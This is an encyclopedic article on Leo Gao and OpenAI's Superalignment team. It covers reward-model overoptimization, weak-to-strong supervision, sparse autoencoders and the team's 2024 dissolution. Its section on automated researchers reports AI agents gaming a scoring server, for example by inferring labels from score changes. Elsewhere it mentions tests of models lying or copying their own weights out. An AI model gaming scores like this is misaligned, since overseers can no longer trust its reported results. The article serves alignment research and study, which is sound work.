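# Leo Gao and OpenAI's Superalignment team: its research, its 2024 dissolution and Gao's later interpretability work

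## Leo Gao and the launch of the Superalignment team, 2023

Leo Gao is a machine learning researcher at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. He works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to align AI much smarter than people, and Gao was one of its researchers. The company dissolved the team in May 2024. Gao stayed at OpenAI and has since worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

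Before joining OpenAI, Gao worked on open-source language models. In July 2020 Gao, Connor Leahy and Sid Black founded EleutherAI, which began as a Discord server for people who wanted to build an open replication of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. Gao worked on the group's early releases, including the Pile (2020), a large collection of text for training language models, and GPT-Neo (2021), an openly available language model. By October 2022 Gao was at OpenAI. That month Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which measured how the company's main alignment method goes wrong when engineers optimize too heavily.

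### Why OpenAI expected human feedback to fail

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. It works well as long as the people comparing the answers can tell good ones from bad ones.

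Even then, the reward model only approximates human judgement, and training hard enough against it ends up exploiting its errors. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Human labels cost too much for a careful study of the effect, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

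The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. When the optimization consisted of drawing *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed the curve $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model has moved from its starting point. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly enough with the proxy's size to make the peak predictable. Four years later, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats this experiment as its closest empirical predecessor, but notes that Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data.

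The gold judge in that experiment was right by definition, but the worry behind the Superalignment team was that human judges would stop being right. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), which Gao co-wrote, gives the example of an assistant that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run. If they rated it anyway, they would reward whatever looked good to them. Leike, who co-led the team, made the same point about truth on a podcast in July 2023, saying that RLHF reinforces what the rater believes and so trains a model to tell people what they want to hear.

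### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Their stated goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by mid-2027. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly more capable than any person, and thought it could arrive within the decade.

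They did not propose to solve the problem directly. They wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and have that system do most of the work. The launch post gives the outline, and Leike filled in much of the detail for the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*:

1. Somebody builds a model capable enough to do alignment research. Leike expected this to happen anyway and did not work on it.
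2. The team trains that model to do the research honestly and well. Where people cannot judge its output unaided, other AI systems help them.
3. The team checks the result with methods that played no part in the training, such as automated searches for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the network.
4. To find out whether those checks work, the team deliberately trains some misaligned models and sees whether the checks catch them. Leike wanted harmless targets here, for instance a model that schemes to make a person say a certain catchphrase.
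5. OpenAI runs the automated researcher at a very large scale. It first works out how to align a better version of itself, that version does the same for the next, and the process continues up to superintelligence.

Leike planned the team's timetable by working back from 2027. After two years the team would know which techniques to trust, and after three it would have mostly finished the automated researcher, if a capable enough model existed. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was not capable enough. The team had tried it on alignment research and found it "just not very useful".

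The plan needed a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. The amount was based on what the company had secured by July 2023. Leike explained that this included everything OpenAI could already use and everything in its purchase orders, but left open what share of later purchases would follow. The compute was promised for work on the problem, not strictly to the Superalignment team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It also gave no yearly schedule, which mattered once sources told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received anything close to 20%. The team was small, with about 20 people at the launch and perhaps 30 by the end of the year.

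### Three lines of work

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge alone. It depends on the belief that judging work is easier than producing it. In Leike's simplest example, one model writes some code, a second writes a critique that points to a bug, and a person who would have missed the bug can now confirm it. Filan worried that the second model might learn to write critiques that merely sound right. Leike called the concern valid and wanted to measure the problem. One way is to plant a flaw in a good answer, train a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and compare how often the model can detect the flaw with how often it mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. A wide gap would mean that people relying on the critiques are missing problems the model can detect.

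People will check only part of what an AI system does, however good the oversight. Generalization research studies how the system behaves on the rest. Leike had originally wanted to avoid relying on generalization by making sure that the tasks people checked were a representative sample of all the tasks. By 2023 he had come around to studying it, partly because Sutskever kept raising the question. OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, almost entirely on English instructions, yet it also followed instructions in other languages. ChatGPT's training to refuse criminal requests, however, did not carry over to requests framed as role-play. Leike could not explain the difference and doubted that anyone could. Collin Burns led the new group studying generalization, and Gao worked on its main experiment, in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed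 the weaker model.

Interpretability was mostly a way of checking models. Researchers can read every number that a network computes and change any of them at will, so Leike thought it would be "crazy" not to look inside for signs of deception. But he also called interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. The team preferred to automate it. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI researchers, including Gao, had used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. Most of the explanations were poor. Leike thought this was partly because a network spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for a better unit than the neuron.

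### What would be left for the automated researcher to solve?

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer outside OpenAI, praised the company for committing resources but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan. He could not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier.

Filan put a sharper version to Leike. A useful alignment researcher has to be smart and creative, plan towards a goal through steps that are not obvious, and think very well about how AI systems go wrong. That combination already sounds dangerous. Anyone who can make such a system safe has done much of the work it was meant to do, so Filan asked what problems would remain for it.

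Leike replied that researchers can measure which abilities appear first as models grow. They can test how well a model lies consistently, or copies its own weights out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helps with research. He also argued that the system needs no long-term goals of its own. People can give it small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a paper and proposing the next experiment, and judge each answer immediately rather than wait years to see how the project turned out. This training may produce a less capable system, but OpenAI could accept that because a research assistant used inside the company has no market competitors. But superintelligence would be far more general than a research assistant, and aligning it would demand much more certainty than a set of tests can give. Leike hoped for formal proofs, though he didn't know what they would look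 like.

I find the last part convincing as far as it goes: aligning one narrow system really does leave a harder problem open.

The answer on danger is weaker. Leike wanted AI to do 99% or more of the work, and a person who approves thousands of small pieces may miss their combined effect. The plan then depends on alignment research being easier to judge than to do, but Leike conceded in the same conversation that experts disagreed about which alignment research was any good.

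Leike nonetheless estimated an 85% chance that some version of the plan would succeed, up from about 60% a year before. Traders on a play-money prediction market put the chance of success within four years, a harder target, at 15%.

### The evidence that Gao was on the team

Gao's name does not appear in the launch post, which Leike and Sutskever signed with credit to "Leopold Aschenbrenner and others from the Superalignment team". The best evidence that Gao belonged to the team is a first-page footnote in the December 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, which lists Gao as a primary author and describes the work as "a joint project of the Superalignment Generalization team". The footnote is not a membership list, but a primary author of a team's joint project would ordinarily be read as a member of that team. This inference rests on the footnote, not on a biography or a statement by Gao.

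Gao was probably on the Superalignment team from the start, though this is inferred from indirect evidence. Leike tweeted at the launch that most of the previous alignment team had moved to the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and posts on the Alignment Forum as William S, also recalls that the alignment team "eventually became the Superalignment team". Gao had already published on RLHF in 2022 and had written the neuron paper with Leike, Sutskever and Saunders. The sparse autoencoder paper came out in June 2024, after the team had ended, but Sutskever and Leike were still among its authors, which suggests that the work began while the team existed.

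Gao's co-authorship is weaker evidence of what he believed. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues adopt Leike and Sutskever's plan as their own, but the paper has twelve authors and doesn't distinguish Gao's opinions from the others'.

### Gao's doubts

Gao's own opinions are easier to find in short posts on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers debate. In March and April 2023, before the team existed, Gao's posts there discussed having aligned weaker AIs supervise stronger ones, which is close to the last step of the team's later plan. This works only while each system is not too far ahead of its supervisor. It fails if capability jumps suddenly, because the strongest system that anyone has reason to trust must then supervise one far more capable than itself.

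Burns and colleagues list much the same condition among their assumptions. Progress has to be gradual enough that people have somewhat superhuman models for a good while before superintelligence, and the gap between supervisor and student might have to stay within a factor of about 10,000 in effective computing power. Another assumption, which recalls Gao's 2022 result, is that any concept the team draws out of a strong model, such as honesty, must either withstand heavy optimization or not require it. The paper does not treat these assumptions as true by default.

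Leike thought a fast takeoff was "reasonably likely" and saw automated researchers as the best way to keep up with it, because they might do thousands of years of work in a week. They would help only if OpenAI already had them, and had good reason to trust them, when the takeoff began.

In September 2023, two months after the launch, Gao wrote on LessWrong that no existing plan was very likely to succeed. Taken at face value, that includes the plan of Gao's own team, and it is much less optimistic than Leike's 85%. But in a December 2023 LessWrong post, Gao argued that near-certainty of doom is also an error.

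## What the team studied: weak supervision and the inside of GPT-4

In early 2023, Gao worried that a trusted AI system might have to supervise one far more capable than itself. Nobody can test this with a superhuman AI, so the team used existing models. In what Burns and colleagues presented as the Superalignment team's first paper, a small language model stands in for the human supervisors and a large one for the superhuman AI.

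### A small model as supervisor

For each task, Burns and colleagues did three things:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, then had it label examples it had not seen. Some of these "weak labels" are wrong.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score, the strong ceiling, shows how well the student could have done.

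The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's level to the ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or one half. A student that copies all of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, has a PGR of zero.

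Burns and colleagues had reason to hope that the student would do more than copy the weak labels. A large model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked for. If so, the weak labels only have to get the student to use knowledge it already has.

They tried this on 22 language datasets turned into true-or-false questions, chess puzzles where the model must find the best move, and the human preference data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

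| Task | PGR with weak labels alone | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; over 40% when the gap was small | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
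| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences: 10–20 percentage points more |

Student models outperformed their supervisors on almost every task, though the training objective gave no reason to expect this. Results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that basic RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. Training by much weaker supervisors also made some large models worse at chess than they were without fine-tuning.

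### The confidence loss

A student trained only to match weak labels will eventually learn their errors. On the reward data, when the gap was large, students improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the training examples once. The auxiliary confidence loss counters this by rewarding the student for trusting its own answer:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f_t(x))$$

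CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. $f(x)$ is the probability the student gives to "true", $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability, and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero during the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students.

Suppose the supervisor gives "true" a probability of 0.4, while the student's prediction rounds up to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the student trains towards 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. Training therefore raises the student's confidence in "true", even though the supervisor gave "false" the higher probability.

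The loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it made small students slightly worse. It also assumed that about half the answers were true, because Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounded up. That balance is easy to arrange for true-or-false questions but hard for open-ended work such as writing code.

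### Two ways the experiment may be too easy

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiment and the real problem. They called the first imitation saliency. A future model trained on human text will be very good at predicting what people would say, and may learn to give the answer a person would give even when it knows a better one. The students in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small models, and larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones.

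In an appendix, Burns and colleagues made copying easy by adding the weak model's answer to every prompt. The average PGR fell to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The set-up is artificial, but it suggests that the 80% figure depended on the students being bad at copying the weak model.

The other difference is pretraining leakage. The models had probably read human answers to many similar questions, so the knowledge was easy to draw out. No text contains superhuman answers, and a superhuman model's knowledge may be harder to draw out. To test the effect of leakage, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise vision models that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the best student 64.2% and its ceiling 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%. Leakage cannot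 explain that result, though people also recognise objects in photographs well.

Little is known about Gao's own part. Gao was one of ten primary authors, and the paper does not specify what each of them did. OpenAI's announcement of the work by Burns and colleagues lists Gao as one of eight "authors" and names thirteen other people, including Sutskever, as "contributors".

### Weak supervision in 2025 and 2026

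Later work has clarified when the method is likely to work. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from a supervisor its own size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters. This agrees with the chess results and supports the Superalignment plan's idea of moving up in small steps, but it also suggests the method would work less well if AI capability jumped suddenly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and the student must not train on its answers for too long.

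*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) looks at cases where the strong model is confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots. Good average accuracy can hide these errors, and a loss that rewards confidence could plausibly make them harder to notice.

Some researchers have dropped the weak supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) draws out a model's knowledge without outside labels, and reports results that match or exceed those from training on human labels, even for a general-purpose assistant. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) questions whether the usual benchmarks represent the tasks people will be unable to supervise. It tests such methods on data where a feature other than truth stands out, on data where true and false answers are unbalanced, and on tasks the model cannot do.

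### AI agents take up the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment in which AI agents did the weak-to-strong research. The team included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both co-written the 2023 paper. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a small teacher model, a larger student and a server that returned the PGR for each attempt. The agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

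Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best matched how the student itself grouped them. The human researchers had expected several of the other successful directions to fail.

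The 0.97 may be inflated, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and so tune their methods to the test. Results on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human baseline was about half that. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

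The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical account by Wen and colleagues identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers have not yet shown that the method that scored 0.97 helps a production model.

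The agents also cheated. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed single answers and used the change in score to work out the correct labels. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, but they were able to detect and disqualify the entries because the problem has a known right answer.

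This is the closest anyone has come to the automated researcher that Leike and Sutskever proposed in 2023, and progress since then has been quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each but could not revise an idea after seeing results. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitoring system caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs.

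Both projects gave the agents a number to maximise. Much of alignment research has no such number, so a person has to judge the agents' work and could miss their mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests testing agents on research that people have completed too recently for it to be in the agents' training data. That would measure judgement on less clearly defined problems, where the 2023 plan most depended on it.

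### How a sparse autoencoder reads GPT-4

The team also wanted a way to check a model without relying on its answers. This research followed a May 2023 project to explain GPT-2's neurons. Gao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study features instead of individual neurons. Their paper, published after the team had ended, credits the project to the "Superalignment Interpretability team".

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one point in a language model, a list of numbers $x$, and rewrites them as a few active features from a very large set. It works in three steps:

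1. The encoder compares $x$ with every feature and gives each a score.
2. The TopK step keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets all the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's own pattern of activations and adds the results, to rebuild $x$ as closely as possible.

In symbols, where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are learned matrices and $b$ is a learned offset:

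$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Training reduces the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. With only $k$ features to use for each word or part of a word, the autoencoder has to find patterns that recur in the data. Researchers hope these patterns correspond to concepts a person would recognise, but the training does not guarantee it.

Earlier sparse autoencoders used an L1 penalty instead of TopK, adding the sum of the feature scores times a constant to the error. The penalty pushes many scores to zero, but it also shrinks the scores that should stay large. Researchers had to tune the constant by trial and error to get the number of active features they wanted. TopK sets that number directly and needs no penalty. For the same number of active features, it gave better reconstructions than the standard L1 design, and its advantage grew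 as the autoencoders got larger. Its drawback is that every word gets exactly $k$ features, whether it is "the" or the key word in a complicated argument.

### Sixteen million features

In large autoencoders, many features also stopped activating early in training and never recovered. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die this way without countermeasures. To prevent this, they started the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder and added a training term that made dead features predict whatever the active ones had failed to reconstruct. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million features, only 7% of which were dead after training on GPT-4's activations on 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

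The reconstruction error fell predictably as autoencoders grew. For GPT-4, with $n$ features of which $k$ are active, the fitted law is

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as features are added. With the published coefficients, doubling $n$ at $k = 32$ cuts it by about 11%. The second term doesn't depend on $n$, and at $k = 32$ it leaves an error about a fifth as large as that from always guessing the average activations. Gao and colleagues had not expected this remaining error, and suggested that the activations may contain noise or other structure that sparse features cannot capture. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

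A low error does not make the features useful, so Gao and colleagues measured quality in four other ways:

- **Known concepts.** They checked whether some single feature could answer each of 61 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it was in French.
- **Simple explanations.** They looked for short text patterns that predicted when a feature would activate. An explanation has to be narrow enough: "the word *stop*" sounds right for a feature that activates only after "don't stop" or "can't stop", but it is far too broad.
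- **Narrow effects.** They removed one feature at a time and measured how much of the model's output changed. In GPT-2, removing a feature affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible outputs, compared with 60% for one of the model's ordinary internal channels.
- **Lost performance.** They put the reconstructed activations back into the model in place of the real ones and measured how well it still predicted text.

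More features generally improved all four. But with the 16-million-feature reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on another common measure, but zero on that scale is a model with that layer's activations wiped out, a baseline so low that almost any reconstruction scores well. The compute figure is more informative, and it means that someone who inspects only the features can miss much of what GPT-4 is using. Many of the features found in GPT-4 also still lacked a single clear meaning.

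Gao's part is much better documented here than in the weak-to-strong paper. Gao was the sole primary contributor. The contribution statement credits Gao with the training code, the basic infrastructure for the GPT-4 experiments, most of the scaling and design experiments, and the known-concepts measure. It also mentions "early explorations into circuit sparsity", which Gao later returned to. Gabriel Goh suggested using TopK, which dates from 2013. The statement lists Leike and Sutskever as managing and leading the team, and credits them with no experiments.

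### Have sparse autoencoders proved useful?

The machine-learning conference ICLR selected the paper by Gao and colleagues for an oral presentation in 2025. One author had hoped, in the Alignment Forum discussion of the paper, that a reliable recipe would help researchers "bump into the limitations faster", and they did so in less than a year.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared simple classifiers trained on autoencoder features with classifiers trained by ordinary methods. They chose conditions in which the features ought to help, such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. For detecting harmful intent in users' requests, a simple classifier on the raw activations did better than one on the features, especially on unfamiliar kinds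 of request. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The best evidence in favour of sparse autoencoders comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied why a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, can start behaving badly in unrelated conversations. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the fine-tuning, and found a feature linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model behave badly, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned model behave better.

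These results are compatible. DeepMind's researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, so they could train a detector directly. The OpenAI researchers did not know in advance which concept mattered. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts and other methods for acting on known ones. The Superalignment team wanted to find warning signs that nobody had thought to look for, so discovery is the more relevant use. For that use, the missing part of GPT-4's activations is a serious problem, because a search through the features cannot find a warning sign that the autoencoder failed to capture.

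## The departures and the end of the team, November 2023 to August 2024

The Superalignment team effectively lost Sutskever, one of its two leaders, in November 2023, four months after it was formed. On 17 November OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest. Within days nearly all of the roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024). Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the firing. Altman soon returned as chief executive, and Sutskever left the board.

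Sutskever testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had spent a year collecting evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty and had produced a 52-page document. Fortune (2026) reported that his memo to the board accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against each other. These accusations were not directly about the Superalignment team, but Sutskever told the court that such conduct got in the way of any "grand goal", including building safe AGI (AI that can do most tasks as well as people).

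Sutskever also testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. In a LessWrong comment from around the end of 2025, Gao, who posts there as leogao, found it "notable that ilya only caved very late into the incident", when the board had all but lost. That timing fits Sutskever's explanation. He seems to have given up on winning without changing his mind about Altman, and in 2026 he still defended the reasons for the firing. He did criticize how the board handled it, calling the process rushed, the other directors inexperienced and their legal advice poor, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Gao commented only on when Sutskever gave in, not on whether the board was right.

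Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI. Some reports said he was leading the team remotely, but sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) denied it. They said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and no say in its direction. If they are right, Leike led the team alone for its last six months. Leike had also lost the one colleague with enough standing in the company to win arguments about compute.

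### Departures before May 2024

William Saunders, a manager in Gao's field of interpretability, resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024. He had managed four people who tried to understand the features inside language models in context, and their work led to an open-source tool called the transformer debugger.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, both primary authors of the weak-to-strong paper with Gao, were the next to leave. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dismissed them, and that it had already moved Izmailov off the team. The report gives no reason for the dismissals, and neither man responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

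Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April. He told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI".

### Sutskever and Leike leave

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* that Leike followed within hours, posting only "I resigned". A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that Sutskever's exit was the last straw for Leike after a series of disagreements with the company.

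When he left, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman and its other leaders. Leike criticised the company when he explained his resignation in a thread on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years, and that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". A LessWrong post, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, reproduces much of the thread.

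Leike's complaint went beyond compute. His list of neglected work included security, monitoring, confidentiality and the effects of AI on society. Most of these lay outside his team's research, so giving the team more compute would not have addressed them.

The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had "effectively dissolved" the team. The company described the change as integrating the group more deeply across its research. It said the integration had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn gives a different order of events, in which Leike resigned and OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

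Both accounts can be true if managers planned the change before they told the staff, but then the two resignations cannot be the whole reason for it. Outsiders had no sign of such a plan. When the LessWrong post first went up, its author understood that John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, would take over the Superalignment team.

Altman replied briefly to Leike on X: "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it". On 18 May, Brockman posted a longer reply signed "Sam and Greg". They thanked Leike, said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step".

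Kahn took this as a turn from theoretical work on future models to testing the models OpenAI was currently building. That contrast is a little unfair to the team, whose published research consisted of experiments on existing models such as GPT-2 and GPT-4. Those experiments differed from such testing in their purpose, which was to find methods that would still work once people could no longer judge a model's answers. A company can test each new release very thoroughly without developing such methods. Neither Axios nor Kahn reports any response from the two men to Leike's complaint about compute.

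### Did OpenAI break its promise on compute?

In 2023, OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that July, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn it never received anything close to this. Its compute came out of the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers who need more between budget meetings can ask for "flex" compute, but the sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

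Leike described the compute shortage publicly, but all the other details come from anonymous sources. Someone on the team also told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied the team's requests and that this blocked its work. It is fairly safe to conclude that the team had much less compute than it needed.

Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024 is harder to say, because the company never told the team how to count the 20%. One source told Kahn that OpenAI might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team should have received a little over 4% in its ten months. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, the team should have received almost nothing yet. The account from Kahn's sources rules out the first reading, but they gave no figure for what the team received, so the other two remain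 open. OpenAI could also have argued that work by other teams counted, since it had promised the compute to the problem as a whole.

Such a loose promise was little help to the people who had to plan experiments around it. Even if OpenAI broke no schedule by refusing the requests, that is hard to reconcile with the importance it had publicly given the team.

Kahn's sources also disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that access got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, while one said that the shortage had been there from the beginning. The timing matters to a dispute among LessWrong readers that week. One commenter called Superalignment "safety-washing", a show of concern by a company that would only do alignment work when it didn't get in the way of racing ahead. Another replied that a company interested only in its image would have courted policymakers,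 who had mostly never heard of the team, rather than publish specialised research. This commenter thought OpenAI contained rival factions, and that the one most concerned with safety had lost power.

If the shortage grew worse only after Sutskever's defeat, the second explanation fits better. A shortage from the first day would suggest that the leadership never meant to give the team what it had announced, though slow budgeting could also have caused it. The sources favour a decline after November by five to one, but all six could be right, because the team may have started with too little and then found it harder to get more.

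Musk's lawsuit has added little on this point. Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", but WIRED's account of his testimony has nothing about the team's compute. His interests as a witness were also mixed, since he was estranged from Altman and Brockman but held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case centred on Musk's allegation that Altman and Brockman had broken commitments to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, so the verdict does not settle whether the company kept its promises to its own researchers.

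### The exit agreements

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. They had reason to fear this. That same week, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees for life from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose equity they had already earned.

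Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision, called himself "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and invited former employees who had signed to contact him. The LessWrong post's author objected that the threat mattered whether or not OpenAI had ever carried it out. The objection is fair, because a threat can keep people quiet even if no one acts on it. A friendly or silent departure from OpenAI in this period is therefore weak evidence of what the person thought.

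### Who left and who stayed

OpenAI made Schulman the scientific lead for its alignment work, a job he held for less than three months. In August he left for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers, where Leike also went to work. Brockman began an extended leave at about the same time, though The Information reported that the two moves appeared to be unrelated. Sutskever had by then started a competing AI company.

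Many others left that summer. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among them. Including Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, at least seven of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had now left. Wu had also worked with Gao on sparse autoencoders.

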